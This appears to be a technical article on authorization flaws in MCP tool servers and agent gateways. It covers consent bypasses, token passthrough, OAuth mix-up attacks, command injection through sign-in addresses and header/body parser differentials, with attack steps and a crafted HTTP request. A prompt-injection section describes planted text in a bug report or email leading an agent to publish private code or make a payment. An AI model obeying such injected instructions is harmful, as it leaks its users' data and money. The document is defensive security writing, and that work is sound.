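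One of the affected servers belonged to the payments company Square and gave agents access to merchant data and transactions. It had its own consent page, but the researchers bypassed it by starting a sign-in, approving the page themselves and copying the address the server then sent their browser to. When a victim opened that address, the browser went directly to Square's authorization server, which relied on an earlier approval and showed no prompt. In a demonstration, this single click gave the researchers access to the victim's account through the server's tools, which could retrieve transaction history and bank account details.

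Square's first fix restricted the redirect URIs that new clients could register. Clients registered before the fix kept their redirect URIs, so the attack still worked through them.

A consent page therefore works only if the sign-in finishes in the same browser where the user approved it. After Alice approves, the gateway should set a cookie in her browser and link it to a random `state` value. When the browser returns from the calendar service, the gateway checks the cookie against the returned `state` and rejects the sign-in if they don't match. It must not set the cookie before she approves, because opening an attacker's link could then give her browser a valid cookie without her consent.

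An attacker who controls another subdomain of the same site may be able to plant a cookie in Alice's browser. Obsidian Security researchers tested this against the tool server of Wix, a website-building company, by simulating a hijacked subdomain on their own machine. They found a weakness in the cookie, but a real attack would also have needed a vulnerable subdomain. Giving the cookie a name that starts with `__Host-` prevents the attack, because browsers then tie the cookie to the exact host that set it.

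Another server, which Obsidian does not name, never asked for consent. It also left the client's redirect URI unprotected in the `state` value, as did some servers that Zhou and colleagues tested.

### Token passthrough

The access tokens that the unnamed server gave to clients also worked at the company's underlying API, so an attacker who obtained one could bypass the server. Obsidian calls this token passthrough, which means forwarding a client's token unchanged to another service.

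Passthrough is an imperfect fix for the confused deputy problem. If the gateway forwarded Alice's own token, the repository service could identify her as the requester and apply her limits. But the token would then have to work at both the gateway and the repository service, so anyone who held it could use it at either.

This undermines any limits the gateway sets. Suppose the gateway allows each user 100 calls an hour and blocks deletions. Alice's client, or a thief with her token, could send the token directly to the repository service and bypass both limits. If other services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use the token at the others.

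Forwarding a client's token also makes the logs less reliable. The gateway may be unable to read a token from another company's authorization server, and then it cannot tell which client is calling. The repository service's log may show Alice's client as the source of a request that the gateway forwarded. If data leaks through the gateway, investigators may find no trace of the gateway in that log.

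For these reasons, the specification bans passthrough and requires a separate token for the outside service. WorkOS (2026), which sells sign-in software, reports that many developers still omit the audience check.

The ban on token passthrough does not specify whose authority the separate token should carry. A gateway that uses one shared token for Alice and Bob complies with the ban but can still be a confused deputy.

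### Caller identity confusion

A tool server can also reuse one caller's authorization for another without anyone tampering with a sign-in. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this caller identity confusion. After a legitimate user authorizes the server, it stores the result and treats every later request as authorized. Anyone else who can send the server a tool call can then act under that user's authorization without obtaining a token.

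The researchers analysed 6,137 servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Their software, MCPAuthChecker, located the code that runs when a tool call arrives, traced it to sensitive operations such as running commands, opening files or contacting other services, and looked for an authorization check along each path. If it found authorization code but could not determine whether the code applied to every call, it ran the server and called the tool to see whether the call succeeded. In an evaluation on sample projects, the authorization analysis found 92.3% of the relevant cases in Python and 90.1% in JavaScript and TypeScript.

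Huang and colleagues report that 2,846 servers (46.4%) handled authorization insecurely. This figure combines missing, cached and reused authorization, so it does not show how many servers reused one caller's approval for another. Their breakdown by type comes closer to an answer:

| How the server handled authorization | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced it correctly at each call | 2,554 | 44.7% |
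| Made no check | 1,279 | 22.4% |
| Checked once, then reused the stored result | 242 | 4.2% |
| Checked while running, but relied on stored state or partial checks | 1,639 | 28.7% |

Of these 5,714 entries, 3,160 (55.3%) are insecure. Neither number matches the headline result, and the paper does not explain the difference. Only the 242 entries in the third row clearly reused authorization. The last row probably includes more, but it also covers checks that were merely incomplete. On this breakdown, the share that reused authorization is between 4% and 33%.

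The clearest examples of harm come from tool servers for the messaging service Slack and for Amazon's cloud billing data, which signed in once at startup with powerful credentials and used them for every later call. Anyone who could reach the Slack server's tools could read or post messages under a legitimate account, and Slack could not distinguish this from normal use. Another server let callers run commands through a Git tool, and others let them control a browser, mouse and keyboard. These servers did not authenticate callers at all, so they are better examples of missing authorization than of credential reuse.

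In a separate check of 87 popular MCP-related projects, each with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, the researchers found 8 with similar authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely. Two of these already had CVE numbers.

The danger depends on who can reach the server. A stdio server on Alice's laptop normally serves only her, so reusing her authorization is harmless unless somebody exposes the server to a network. The study assumes an attacker who can already send tool calls to an authorized server, so its totals probably overstate how many servers a stranger could exploit in their normal setup.

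Huang and colleagues recommend that a server create a separate session for each connection and tie it to the caller's identity. The NSA notes that MCP leaves this link between session and identity to developers. The July 2026 revision of MCP has no sessions at the protocol level, so a server that follows it must verify the caller's token on every request.

Some servers need to keep data between requests, such as the contents of a shopping cart. They give the client a handle, a string that identifies the stored data, and the client sends it back with later requests. If a server accepts a handle from anyone who presents it, Bob can use Alice's handle to view or change her data. The Model Context Protocol forbids servers from treating a handle as proof of identity and recommends storing it with the user ID from the verified token.

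### Prompt injection through a broker

Bob and the stranger both lack the permissions they want to use, but prompt injection works through a user who has them. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) classifies prompt injection as a confused deputy attack, in which the agent has legitimate authority but injected text directs it toward the attacker's goal.

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to summarize new bug reports. One of them, written by a stranger, includes an instruction to copy the billing code into a public repository. If the model follows the instruction, Alice's client sends the gateway two ordinary tool calls, one to read the code and one to publish it. The gateway confirms that the calls come from Alice and that she has permission for both, attaches the repository token and forwards them. The stranger can then read the code in the public repository.

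A vault or gateway that hides the repository token from the model does not prevent this, because the stranger never needs the token. The injected instruction only has to make the agent request an action, and the broker supplies the credential. DataRobot, which sells AI software, acknowledges this limit in *Credentials should never reach the model*.

ZenML, which makes tools for running machine learning systems, documents a demonstration proxy that adds the real credential to an agent's outgoing requests. The agent has a temporary token for the proxy. An agent compromised by prompt injection could read this token and call the proxy directly. It would not learn the real credential, but the token does not limit which requests it can send to an allowed service.

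The NSA describes a similar danger with GitHub's tool server. Users gave the server blanket access to act for them, which let malicious or compromised tools read private repositories and publish their contents in public ones.

Alice is allowed to make both calls in the bug report example, so checking her permissions would not have stopped them, even though they had no connection to the task she requested. The gateway is not a confused deputy by the formal definition above, since both it and Alice have access to the target.

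That connection can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarize invoices in an inbox. One email contains a request for a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent, which handles finance, but leaves out the restriction to read-only work. The payment tool receives a valid credential and carries out the request. The final service can authenticate its caller but cannot detect that text in an email caused the call.

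*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026), a draft standard that expired in September 2026, forbids the broker to use the agent's stated reason when deciding whether to approve a request, because a model compromised by prompt injection would also write that reason. The broker records the reason for later investigation and bases its decision on the agent's identity, the requested action, the written policy and past behavior.

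### Per-user tokens and token exchange

The most direct fix for Bob's case is to stop sharing the repository token. In the enterprise gateway that Kumar and colleagues describe, users' calls can run under their own identities from start to finish. After Alice signs in, the gateway stores her token and gives her client a session handle instead. The gateway looks up the token at each call and renews it when needed, so the client never receives it.

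If the gateway also uses each user's personal token at the repository service, that service can enforce the user's limits itself. It will reject Bob's request for the billing code even if the gateway's own check has a bug. This resembles Hardy's capability, because each request carries the authority of the person who made it. However, the gateway must store more tokens, and users may have to sign in to each service separately.

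Token exchange can remove some of those extra sign-ins. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard also known as RFC 8693, describe how a service can trade a token it has received for one that works elsewhere. The gateway sends Alice's token to the authorization server with a request like this one, shown without web encoding:

```text
grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
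&subject_token=[the token that Alice's client sent]
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=[a token that identifies the gateway]
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&resource=https://repos.example.com
&scope=issues:read
```

The subject is the person for whom the gateway is acting, and the actor is the gateway itself. The authorization server checks both tokens and its own policy, then issues a new token with contents such as these:

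```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "aud": "https://repos.example.com",
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "scope": "issues:read",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "act": { "sub": "https://mcp.example.com" }
}
```

The `aud` claim names the repository service as the audience, so the token does not work at the gateway. `sub` identifies Alice, and `act` identifies the gateway as the party acting for her. The repository service can therefore apply Alice's limits and record both names. This avoids passthrough because Alice's original token goes only to the authorization server.

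Jones and colleagues call this arrangement delegation. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only Alice and the repository service cannot tell the gateway from her. Her limits still apply, but the log no longer shows that a gateway was involved.

When several agents pass a task along, the token can list earlier actors inside the `act` entry. Jones and colleagues allow services to base access decisions only on the current actor and the token's main entries. The earlier names help investigators, but a service may not refuse a request because an untrusted agent appears earlier in the chain.

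The authorization server should also authenticate whoever requests an exchange. Otherwise, a thief with one stolen token could trade it for tokens to other services. Revoking Alice's original token does not automatically cancel tokens already issued in exchange for it, so those tokens should expire quickly. The token in the standard's example lasts one minute.

In the system that Kumar and colleagues run, an agent acting for a user exchanges its token for one that the gateway accepts, and the new token identifies both the user and the agent. They say the most common configuration error involves the original token's audience. The company must configure its sign-in service to require the agent's application as that audience, because the agent does not yet have a token for the gateway.

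Token exchange works only if the service receiving the new token trusts the authorization server that issued it. A company can arrange this for its own systems, but an outside calendar service may accept only tokens it issued. The gateway then needs a separate sign-in for each user, as in the broker that Brennenstuhl helped build. Tokens also vary in how they describe an agent acting for a person. In the draft proposal *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (April 2026), McGuinness says that existing standards provide the parts but no consistent way to combine them.

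### Authorization of each call

Some services accept only one credential for the whole company. For these services, Kumar and colleagues' gateway checks that the user is allowed to act through the shared service account and logs both the user and the account. The gateway controls who can reach a tool, but the data available through the credential depends on the permissions set by the outside service.

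This division does not fully solve the problem at Alice's company. The shared token gives access to every repository, so if the gateway allows Bob to use the account at all, the repository service will let him read the billing code. The company would need a second service account limited to documentation, or a gateway that checks the repository named in each call.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of common software for building agents: LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All of them let developers limit which tools an agent can use, but none, by default, checks the values in a call against a policy and blocks the call if the check fails. If a developer gave an agent a refund tool, for example, the software would accept whatever amount or customer the model supplied.

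His proposed control, ScopeGate, checks each call before the tool runs. It rejects unlisted tools, argument values outside an approved set, and payments above a limit. For actions with side effects, it can also require a key that prevents accidental repetition. The rules must come from a person or system that the model cannot influence, since a model compromised by prompt injection could otherwise approve its own request.

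Mellafe Zuvic tested this with a simulated merchant account. He gave LangChain a fixed tool call that changed the payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain carried it out. ScopeGate blocked the same call because the new account was not on the approved list. It also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to evade its rules and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that received the reason for each refusal and could retry. It allowed all 10 legitimate calls in a separate test.

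These are small tests by the tool's own developer. An earlier version let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", which shows that the checking code can itself contain mistakes. Approved lists also suit payouts better than email, because a company knows its own payout accounts but can't list in advance everyone Alice might want to email. Approved lists also don't stop a call when an injected instruction names an approved recipient.

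| Remedy | Bob requests the billing code | Injected text requests something Alice may do |
|---|---|---|
| Shared token, with a check on who may use the account | Fails only if Bob may not use the account | Succeeds |
| A separate token for each user | Fails at the repository service | Succeeds |
| Token exchange | Fails at the repository service | Succeeds, unless the new token's scope excludes it |
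| Authorization of each call | Fails if the policy covers repositories | Fails only if the values break a rule |

Per-user tokens therefore work best when combined with checks on each call. Alice's token can limit the assistant to what she is allowed to do, and a rule at the gateway can stop it from copying private code to a public repository, even though she could do so herself.

### Agents that act for no particular user

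A scheduled agent that compiles a nightly report has no user whose token it could use. In Kumar and colleagues' design, it signs in with its own service account. The gateway denies such an agent any access that depends on a user's identity, and the agent cannot use the interactive sign-in through which people get their tokens. A configuration error therefore should not let the agent read Alice's mailbox as Alice.

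Kumar and colleagues do not report attack tests. They separate people from automated agents, which addresses impersonation but leaves the service account's own permissions open to misuse. If the nightly agent reads a bug report with injected instructions, it can use everything its account allows, and nobody is present to refuse a suspicious call. Injected instructions can do much less if the account can only read the data for the agent's report and send the result to a fixed address.

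## How a malicious server can abuse the sign-in process

Checks on tokens and tool calls protect Alice only if her client signs in at the right place, and the client learns that place from the tool server. Suppose she adds a new server to her host and its operator is hostile. The server refuses the first request, as any protected server would, and the client looks for an authorization server's metadata. Genuine metadata has entries such as these:

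```json
{
  "issuer": "https://auth.example.com",
  "authorization_endpoint": "https://auth.example.com/authorize",
  "token_endpoint": "https://auth.example.com/token"
}
```

The client opens the `authorization_endpoint` in Alice's browser. It later sends the authorization code and the PKCE verifier to the `token_endpoint`, along with a client secret if it has one. The hostile operator can choose both addresses, either by running an authorization server or by publishing false metadata on the tool server.

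A client that carelessly passes the sign-in address to the operating system may run the attacker's commands on Alice's computer. If a client sends its codes and secrets to the wrong token endpoint, the attacker gets credentials for a genuine service without running any code on her computer.

OAuth clients traditionally had less reason to worry about malicious servers. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) notes that thousands of applications typically relied on one identity provider, whereas an MCP host connects to many servers. The March 2025 MCP rules already created a risk by having clients look for sign-in metadata at the tool server's own address, and the best-known attack of this kind relied only on that behavior. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* instead traces the danger to the June 2025 revision, which let a tool server name its authorization server.

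### From a web address to a command in mcp-remote

In July 2025, JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* disclosed that a malicious server could run commands on the user's machine during sign-in through mcp-remote, a widely used local sign-in relay. The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, has a CVSS score of 9.6.

The server's text reaches the operating system in these steps:

1. Alice adds the remote server's address to her host's configuration file. The host starts mcp-remote, which contacts the server.
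2. The server replies with error 401, and mcp-remote requests the sign-in metadata.
3. The server returns metadata with a specially written `authorization_endpoint`.
4. The official MCP software development kit (SDK) for TypeScript, which mcp-remote uses, reads this text as a web address and adds the usual sign-in parameters.
5. mcp-remote passes the result to `open`, a popular package that opens an address in the appropriate program.
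6. On Windows, `open` builds a command around the address and gives it to PowerShell, the Windows command interpreter. PowerShell treats part of the address as a command and runs it.

Alice doesn't have to enter a password or approve anything, because the attack happens at the point where a sign-in page should appear.

The SDK required the text to have the form of an address. At first, JFrog's researchers could only start a program already on the machine, without arguments, because the SDK encoded the spaces that a longer command needed. They then found a form of address that the SDK left unencoded, which gave them full control of the command. On macOS and Linux, `open` does not go through a command interpreter, but the researchers could still start programs with limited control over the arguments. They thought that further research might achieve more.

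The 9.6 score reflects an attack that works over a network, needs no account and can severely damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. It is below 10 because the user has to connect to the server. If Alice connects to a legitimate server over unencrypted HTTP, an attacker on her local network can carry out the same attack by replacing the server's replies.

An attack on a credential broker can expose more than one sign-in. The relay stores tokens for the servers Alice uses, and the attacker's commands run with the relay's privileges, so the attacker can probably read those tokens and any other keys saved under her account.

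The flaw affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 of mcp-remote, and version 0.1.16 fixed it. JFrog does not describe the code change. A client can generally guard against such flaws by accepting only ordinary web addresses and opening them without a command interpreter. Other clients' fixes show that doing both is important.

### The same fault in other clients

Developers of several other clients had also trusted the server's sign-in address. In September 2025, the security company Veria Labs described successful attacks on four products in Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (2025):

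| Product | What it did with the address | Result | Vendor's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| use-mcp, Cloudflare's library for web applications | Opened it in a new browser window | Attacker's script ran in the web page | Checked the type of address |
| MCP Inspector, Anthropic's testing tool | Loaded it in its own browser page | Commands ran on the user's machine | Blocked dangerous types of address in the TypeScript SDK |
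| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | Passed it to a Windows command interpreter | Commands ran on the user's machine | Stopped using a command interpreter |
| Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent | Passed it to `open` | Commands ran on the user's machine | Replaced `open` and escaped quotation marks |

In the first two products, the researchers used an address that contains a script instead of a location. A browser that opens such an address runs the script with the rights of the page that opened it. On a website built with use-mcp, this could let an attacker take over the user's session.

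MCP Inspector was more dangerous because its browser page works with a small program on the user's machine that can start tool servers. The program accepts requests only with a secret token, but the page's address contained that token, so the attacker's script could read it and make the program start anything. This flaw is CVE-2025-58444, separate from the earlier Inspector flaw, CVE-2025-49596.

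Claude Code already rejected any address that did not begin with `http://` or `https://`, but this check was not enough, because a valid web address can contain characters that a command interpreter treats as instructions. The program placed the accepted address in a command for the Windows interpreter `cmd.exe`. The next version used PowerShell instead, and Veria Labs adapted the attack. Anthropic eventually changed the program to pass the address directly to a Windows component that opens it without a command interpreter.

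Google's fix still used PowerShell but escaped the quotation marks in the address so that PowerShell would treat them as plain text. Veria Labs considers this effective but not very robust. That seems fair, since the fix depends on the developers having anticipated every character that PowerShell treats specially.

Ordinary browser protections stopped the attack on two web products. ChatGPT also passed the server's address to the browser, but its content security policy, a set of rules about which scripts a page may run, blocked the script. The Claude web app's own server redirected the browser to the address, and browsers don't run script addresses they receive through a redirect.

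Obsidian Security independently found the same weakness between June and August 2025. The affected products it lists include the desktop program Cherry Studio (CVE-2025-54074) and three web services, Smithery.ai, Lutra.ai and Glue.ai. The code editors VS Code and Windsurf could open a file on the user's machine if the server supplied the address of a file instead of a web page. Windows and macOS often show a warning before running such a file, but some file types have bypassed the warning, and users may dismiss it.

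A rule that allows only `http` and `https` is a good defense against these file and script addresses. Veria Labs regards this change to the TypeScript SDK as the most valuable fix because it protected many programs that used the SDK. However, the rule does not protect against a web address that reaches a command interpreter.

#### OpenCode in October 2026

The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) describes a flaw in the coding agent OpenCode that is almost the same as the one JFrog disclosed. The security company Pillar Security disclosed it on 19 October, fifteen months after JFrog's disclosure. OpenCode took the `authorization_endpoint` from the server and passed it to `open`, which inserted it unescaped into a PowerShell command. The attack worked on Windows and on the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs under Windows,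 but not on macOS or ordinary Linux.

The flaw affected versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32. Somebody had reported the risk in `open` in 2023, and the package's developers fixed it in version 11, but OpenCode still used an older release. OpenCode 1.18.33, released on 28 September, upgraded to a fixed version of the package. It also added a check for web addresses. That check alone would not have stopped this attack, because the attack used an ordinary HTTPS address.

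Pillar proposed a severity score of 9.8 for the OpenCode flaw, slightly above the score for mcp-remote. But OpenCode's users had to start the sign-in themselves to trigger the flaw, whereas mcp-remote began connecting as soon as the host started it.

Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, did not request a CVE number or publish an advisory. Its security policy places MCP servers that a user configures "outside our trust boundary". This exclusion is reasonable for stdio servers, since a user who adds one has already chosen to run its program. It is less convincing for a remote server, which a developer adds to exchange requests and results. The Hacker News notes that an attacker could also take over a legitimate server or acquire its domain after developers have added it.

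### Credentials sent to the wrong token endpoint

Opening the sign-in page safely protects Alice's machine, but her client still has to send the authorization code somewhere. In September 2026, the maintainers of the official MCP SDK for Python disclosed that a malicious tool server could choose that destination. According to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026), affected clients could send an attacker three things:

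- the client secret, a password that identifies the application to the authorization server
- the authorization code from the user's sign-in
- the PKCE verifier that belongs to the code

A malicious server could get the client to send credentials to an attacker in two ways. It could name the attacker's authorization server as its own, and the client would send that server credentials obtained from a different one. It could also supply false metadata that named the genuine authorization server but gave the attacker's address as the token endpoint. The SDK did not always check whether the metadata belonged to the authorization server it named.

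Alice might not notice the attack, because the `authorization_endpoint` can lead to her company's real sign-in page, where she enters her password and approves the request as usual. Her browser returns the authorization code to her client, which sends it to the attacker.

PKCE did not help because it protects a code stolen on its way to the client, and here the client itself sends the attacker both the code and the verifier. The attacker can then exchange them for a token at the genuine authorization server. The Hacker News reports that Cycode, the security company that found the flaw, demonstrated the whole exchange in a test and obtained a token with all the permissions the user had granted to the application.

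The client secret remains useful for longer. An authorization code should work only once, but the secret stays valid until somebody changes it.

The flaw also affected programs that sign in without a user, such as the nightly report agent at Alice's company. These programs send their own credentials directly to the token endpoint, so an attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone to approve a sign-in. The advisory therefore rates the flaw at 7.5 for these programs and 6.5 for interactive sign-in.

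An application was at risk if it used the SDK's OAuth features as a client over the web, held credentials for a genuine service, and could connect to a tool server that the application's owner did not fully control. Tool servers built with the SDK were not at risk, nor were stdio clients or clients that attached tokens obtained another way.

The weakness was public before it was fixed. Belt's *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass* described how a malicious server could combine a real sign-in page with an attacker's token endpoint, and demonstrated the attack with the SDK's own functions. Belt had reported the weakness to Anthropic, which confirmed the analysis but closed the report as a duplicate of an issue already under public discussion.

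#### What to configure after upgrading

The flaw affected versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1 of the Python SDK. In the fixed versions, 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, the client determines which authorization server to expect before fetching any metadata, and rejects metadata that names a different one.

For programs that sign in without a user, this is not enough. A developer typically obtains their credentials in advance and writes them into the program's settings. Unless the settings also say which authorization server issued the credentials, the SDK cannot tell whether the tool server has pointed it to the right one. The developer has to add the `issuer` entry, as in this example for the nightly agent:

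```python
provider = ClientCredentialsOAuthProvider(
    server_url="https://mcp.example.com",
    storage=token_storage,
    client_id="nightly-report",
    client_secret=client_secret,
    issuer="https://auth.example.com",
)
```

With this entry, the SDK sends the secret only after it finds metadata whose issuer is exactly `https://auth.example.com`, and otherwise stops with an error. According to the SDK's reference page, Model Context Protocol's *client_credentials*, the SDK still uses whichever authorization server it discovers if the entry is missing. The entry will be required in version 3.0.

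The same applies to `PrivateKeyJWTOAuthProvider`, the SDK's component for programs that prove their identity with a signed statement instead of a secret. A stolen statement is less useful than a stolen secret because it expires. Statements created by the SDK's helper expire after five minutes by default. If `issuer` is set, the SDK doesn't create the statement until it has found the right metadata.

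Developers can easily miss this step. Version 1.30.0 warns when the entry is absent, but Python hides this type of warning by default, according to The Hacker News. An older component, `RFC7523OAuthClientProvider`, has no `issuer` setting, so its users have to move to one of the other two.

Registrations that interactive clients saved before the upgrade lack a record of the authorization server that issued them, and upgrading does not add one. Developers should delete these registrations once so that the client registers again. If a client may have connected to an untrusted server, its owner should also replace the client secret and revoke its tokens.

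Checking the metadata does not prevent every credential leak from the client. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* lists another 2026 flaw in the Python SDK, in which clients followed redirects from a tool server to any other host. They forwarded custom headers, which could include an API key, and for some types of redirect they also resent the request body. A key could therefore reach a host the user had never chosen, even if the configured address was correct.

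### Mix-up attacks with two authorization servers

A hostile authorization server can also carry out a mix-up attack, in which it obtains a code from an honest authorization server even though its own metadata gives its name truthfully. *Hardening OAuth in the newest 2026-07-28 MCP Release Candidate* (DeCock, 2026) explains that this is possible when a client uses several authorization servers and an attacker controls one of them. MCP clients often use several, and a malicious tool server can send the client to one that the tool server's operator controls.

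Suppose Alice's company uses the honest server `auth.example.com`, and the attacker runs `auth.attacker.example`. The attack works like this:

1. Alice connects to the attacker's tool server, which lists `auth.attacker.example` as its authorization server. Her client records that issuer and opens its sign-in page.
2. The attacker's page immediately redirects her browser to the genuine sign-in page at `auth.example.com`, with a request that the honest server will accept.
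3. Alice signs in and approves. The honest server sends an authorization code to her client.
4. The client has no record of the redirect. It sends the code and the PKCE verifier to the token endpoint at `auth.attacker.example`.
5. The attacker exchanges them at the honest server for an access token.

For the second step, the attacker needs a client ID that the honest server recognizes. Client ID Metadata Documents make this easy, because a client can use the same public ID everywhere. The request also passes through the attacker's page, so the attacker can change the `resource` parameter from the malicious tool server to the company's gateway. The resulting token would have the gateway as its audience, so it would pass the gateway's audience check.

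Checking the `state` value doesn't reveal the attack either. Alice's client started the sign-in and receives the response, so the check passes as long as the attacker leaves `state` unchanged. Alice may see nothing odd about her company's sign-in page, particularly if she uses it for many services.

#### How checking the issuer stops the attack

The remedy is for the honest server to identify itself when it returns the code. It adds an `iss` parameter containing its issuer, and the client compares this with the issuer it recorded before opening the browser:

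```text
Recorded before sign-in:   https://auth.attacker.example
Returned with the code:    https://auth.example.com
```

The two values differ, so the client must stop. The Model Context Protocol requires this comparison before the client sends the code to any token endpoint. The attacker cannot simply change the value to match, because the honest server's response goes through Alice's browser to her client, not through the attacker's server.

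The attacker could try to make the two values match by listing `https://auth.example.com` as the issuer in the false metadata, so that the client records the honest issuer from the start. But the client would reject this metadata when it checks that metadata comes from the issuer it names. Clients need both checks because the metadata check prevents the attacker from posing as the honest server, while the `iss` check prevents the attacker from using the honest server's codes under another name.

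The metadata check alone would not stop the attack Belt demonstrated, because the false metadata listed the attacker's own address as the issuer, which matched the address where the client found the metadata. Belt also suggested requiring the sign-in page and token endpoint to be on the same host as the issuer. This would stop attacks in which the metadata lists the legitimate sign-in page directly, but not attacks that start on the attacker's page and then redirect to the legitimate one. It would also reject legitimate services that host the sign-in page and token endpoint separately.

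A client can check `iss` and still be vulnerable in other ways. Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 2.0.0* compared clients in July 2026 and listed only version 2.0.0 of the SDK as validating the issuer, but the September flaw affected that version too. A program that signs in without a user never receives an authorization response, so it has no `iss` value to check and depends on the `issuer` entry in its settings.

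*Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026), the proposal behind MCP's rule, discusses another established defense, in which a client uses a different redirect URI for each authorization server and rejects a code that arrives at the wrong one. This is impractical with metadata documents because they contain a fixed list of redirect URIs, while a client may meet new authorization servers at any time. It is possible with Dynamic Client Registration, but burdensome to operate.

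The July 2026 revision requires clients to check `iss` if the response contains it, but only recommends that authorization servers send it. If the company's authorization server omits the value, Alice's client may have nothing to compare. Clients must reject a response without `iss` if the metadata includes a declaration that the server sends it. But in a mix-up attack, the client has the attacker's metadata, and the attacker can leave that declaration out.

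Protection therefore depends partly on software that the client's developer does not control. Duende IdentityServer, the authorization server that DeCock's company sells, sends the value by default, but administrators can turn this off. A future revision of Model Context Protocol is expected to require authorization servers to send the value. Lauber's proposal did not require this because some existing servers do not yet send it.

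## How messages are parsed, and what happens when components disagree

An authenticated client can still send a message that two programs read differently, a disagreement that security researchers call a parser differential. If the program that checks the message reads a permitted tool name and the program that acts on it reads a forbidden one, the forbidden call gets past the check. This is especially dangerous at a credential broker, where the program that acts on the message can also use the stored credentials.

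### From the headers to the tool

Suppose Alice's company puts a filter in front of its gateway to enforce Bob's limits. A tool call from Bob's client then goes through five steps:

1. The filter reads the HTTP headers and decides whether to let the request through.
2. The gateway decodes the body, turning JSON text into fields and values that its code can use.
3. The gateway checks the arguments against the tool's input schema.
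4. The gateway uses the tool name to choose a tool server and a credential, then sends that server a new message.
5. The tool server decodes the new message and runs the tool.

The July 2026 revision of MCP requires clients to copy parts of the request body into the headers, so the filter doesn't have to decode the body. `Mcp-Method` gives the operation and `Mcp-Name` gives the tool. Before this change, according to the MCP proposal behind it, a load balancer had to parse the entire body to identify the requested tool. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, reports that in most cases it has seen, companies never wrote rules for individual tools, and MCP traffic passed through unchecked.

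A tool server can also mark individual arguments to be copied into headers. If it marks the `repository` argument of `read_file`, the client adds an `Mcp-Param-Repository` header, and the filter can keep Bob out of the billing repository without reading the body. The model usually supplies these arguments and may have read an attacker's text first, so a line break in a value could add a header the attacker chose. Clients must therefore encode unsafe values in Base64, which represents any data in plain characters.

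In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri warn about another risk of copied arguments. If a developer marks an argument for copying and it holds an API key, every proxy and logging system along the route can see the key. The three researchers work at Akamai, which sells protection for web services.

### A header and a body that name different tools

Suppose Bob may use `search_docs` but not `read_file`, which can open any repository. An ordinary client builds the headers from the body, so they agree. But Bob can write his own client and send this request, shown here without his token and the `_meta` block:

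```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.example.com
Mcp-Name: search_docs
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 12,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_file",
    "arguments": { "repository": "billing", "path": "prices.txt" }
  }
}
```

The filter reads `search_docs` in the header and lets the request through. If the gateway ignores the header, it finds `read_file` in the body and fetches the file with the shared repository token.

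To prevent this, Model Context Protocol requires any server that processes the body to compare it with the headers. If they differ, the server must refuse the request with the web error 400 and a reply such as this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 12,
  "error": {
    "code": -32020,
    "message": "Mcp-Name does not match the tool in the body"
  }
}
```

The server must also refuse a request that lacks a required header. Otherwise, Bob could leave out `Mcp-Name` and hope that the filter has no rule for a missing header. The server must decode any Base64 value before comparing it.

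At Alice's company, the gateway has to compare the headers of each incoming message with its body. The tool server behind it couldn't detect a mismatch in the original, because the gateway writes a new message whose headers match the body.

Earlier revisions of MCP had no `Mcp-Name` header and no such rule. Bob could label his request with an older version, and a gateway that still supports that version might ignore the header. Model Context Protocol therefore recommends that a filter which relies on copied headers reject any request that gives an older version or no version. Rejecting these requests also shuts out honest clients that have not been upgraded, unless the filter parses their messages in full.

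Even new software sometimes uses the old protocol. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a client that tests which version a server supports falls back to the old version if the browser blocks the test. This happens with many servers from 2025 because their lists of permitted headers predate the new headers.

### Field names in the Go SDK

Two programs can also disagree about a message when both read only its body. CVE-2026-27896 is a flaw of this kind in the official Go SDK for MCP. The project's GitHub advisory, *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity* (2026), attributes it to how the SDK handles capitalization in JSON field names. JSON-RPC requires programs to match these names exactly, unlike HTTP header names, which are case-insensitive.

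The SDK decoded messages with Go's standard library, which ignores capitalization when it matches field names, so the SDK accepted `Method` or `METHOD` as `method`. It also treated the old long s and the kelvin symbol as the ordinary letters s and k.

A filter that looks for the exact field `method` might miss a tool call in a message that uses `Method` and let the message through. A tool server built with the Go SDK would run the call. The Python and TypeScript SDKs would reject the same message, so a company could test its filter with a Python server, find no problem, and be exposed once it added a Go server.

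The advisory rates the flaw as high severity. Its CVSS entries list no damage to the flawed program but serious damage to other systems, which makes sense for a flaw that matters only when something else relies on the same message. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-27896*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation as of 26 February 2026, the day of the advisory.

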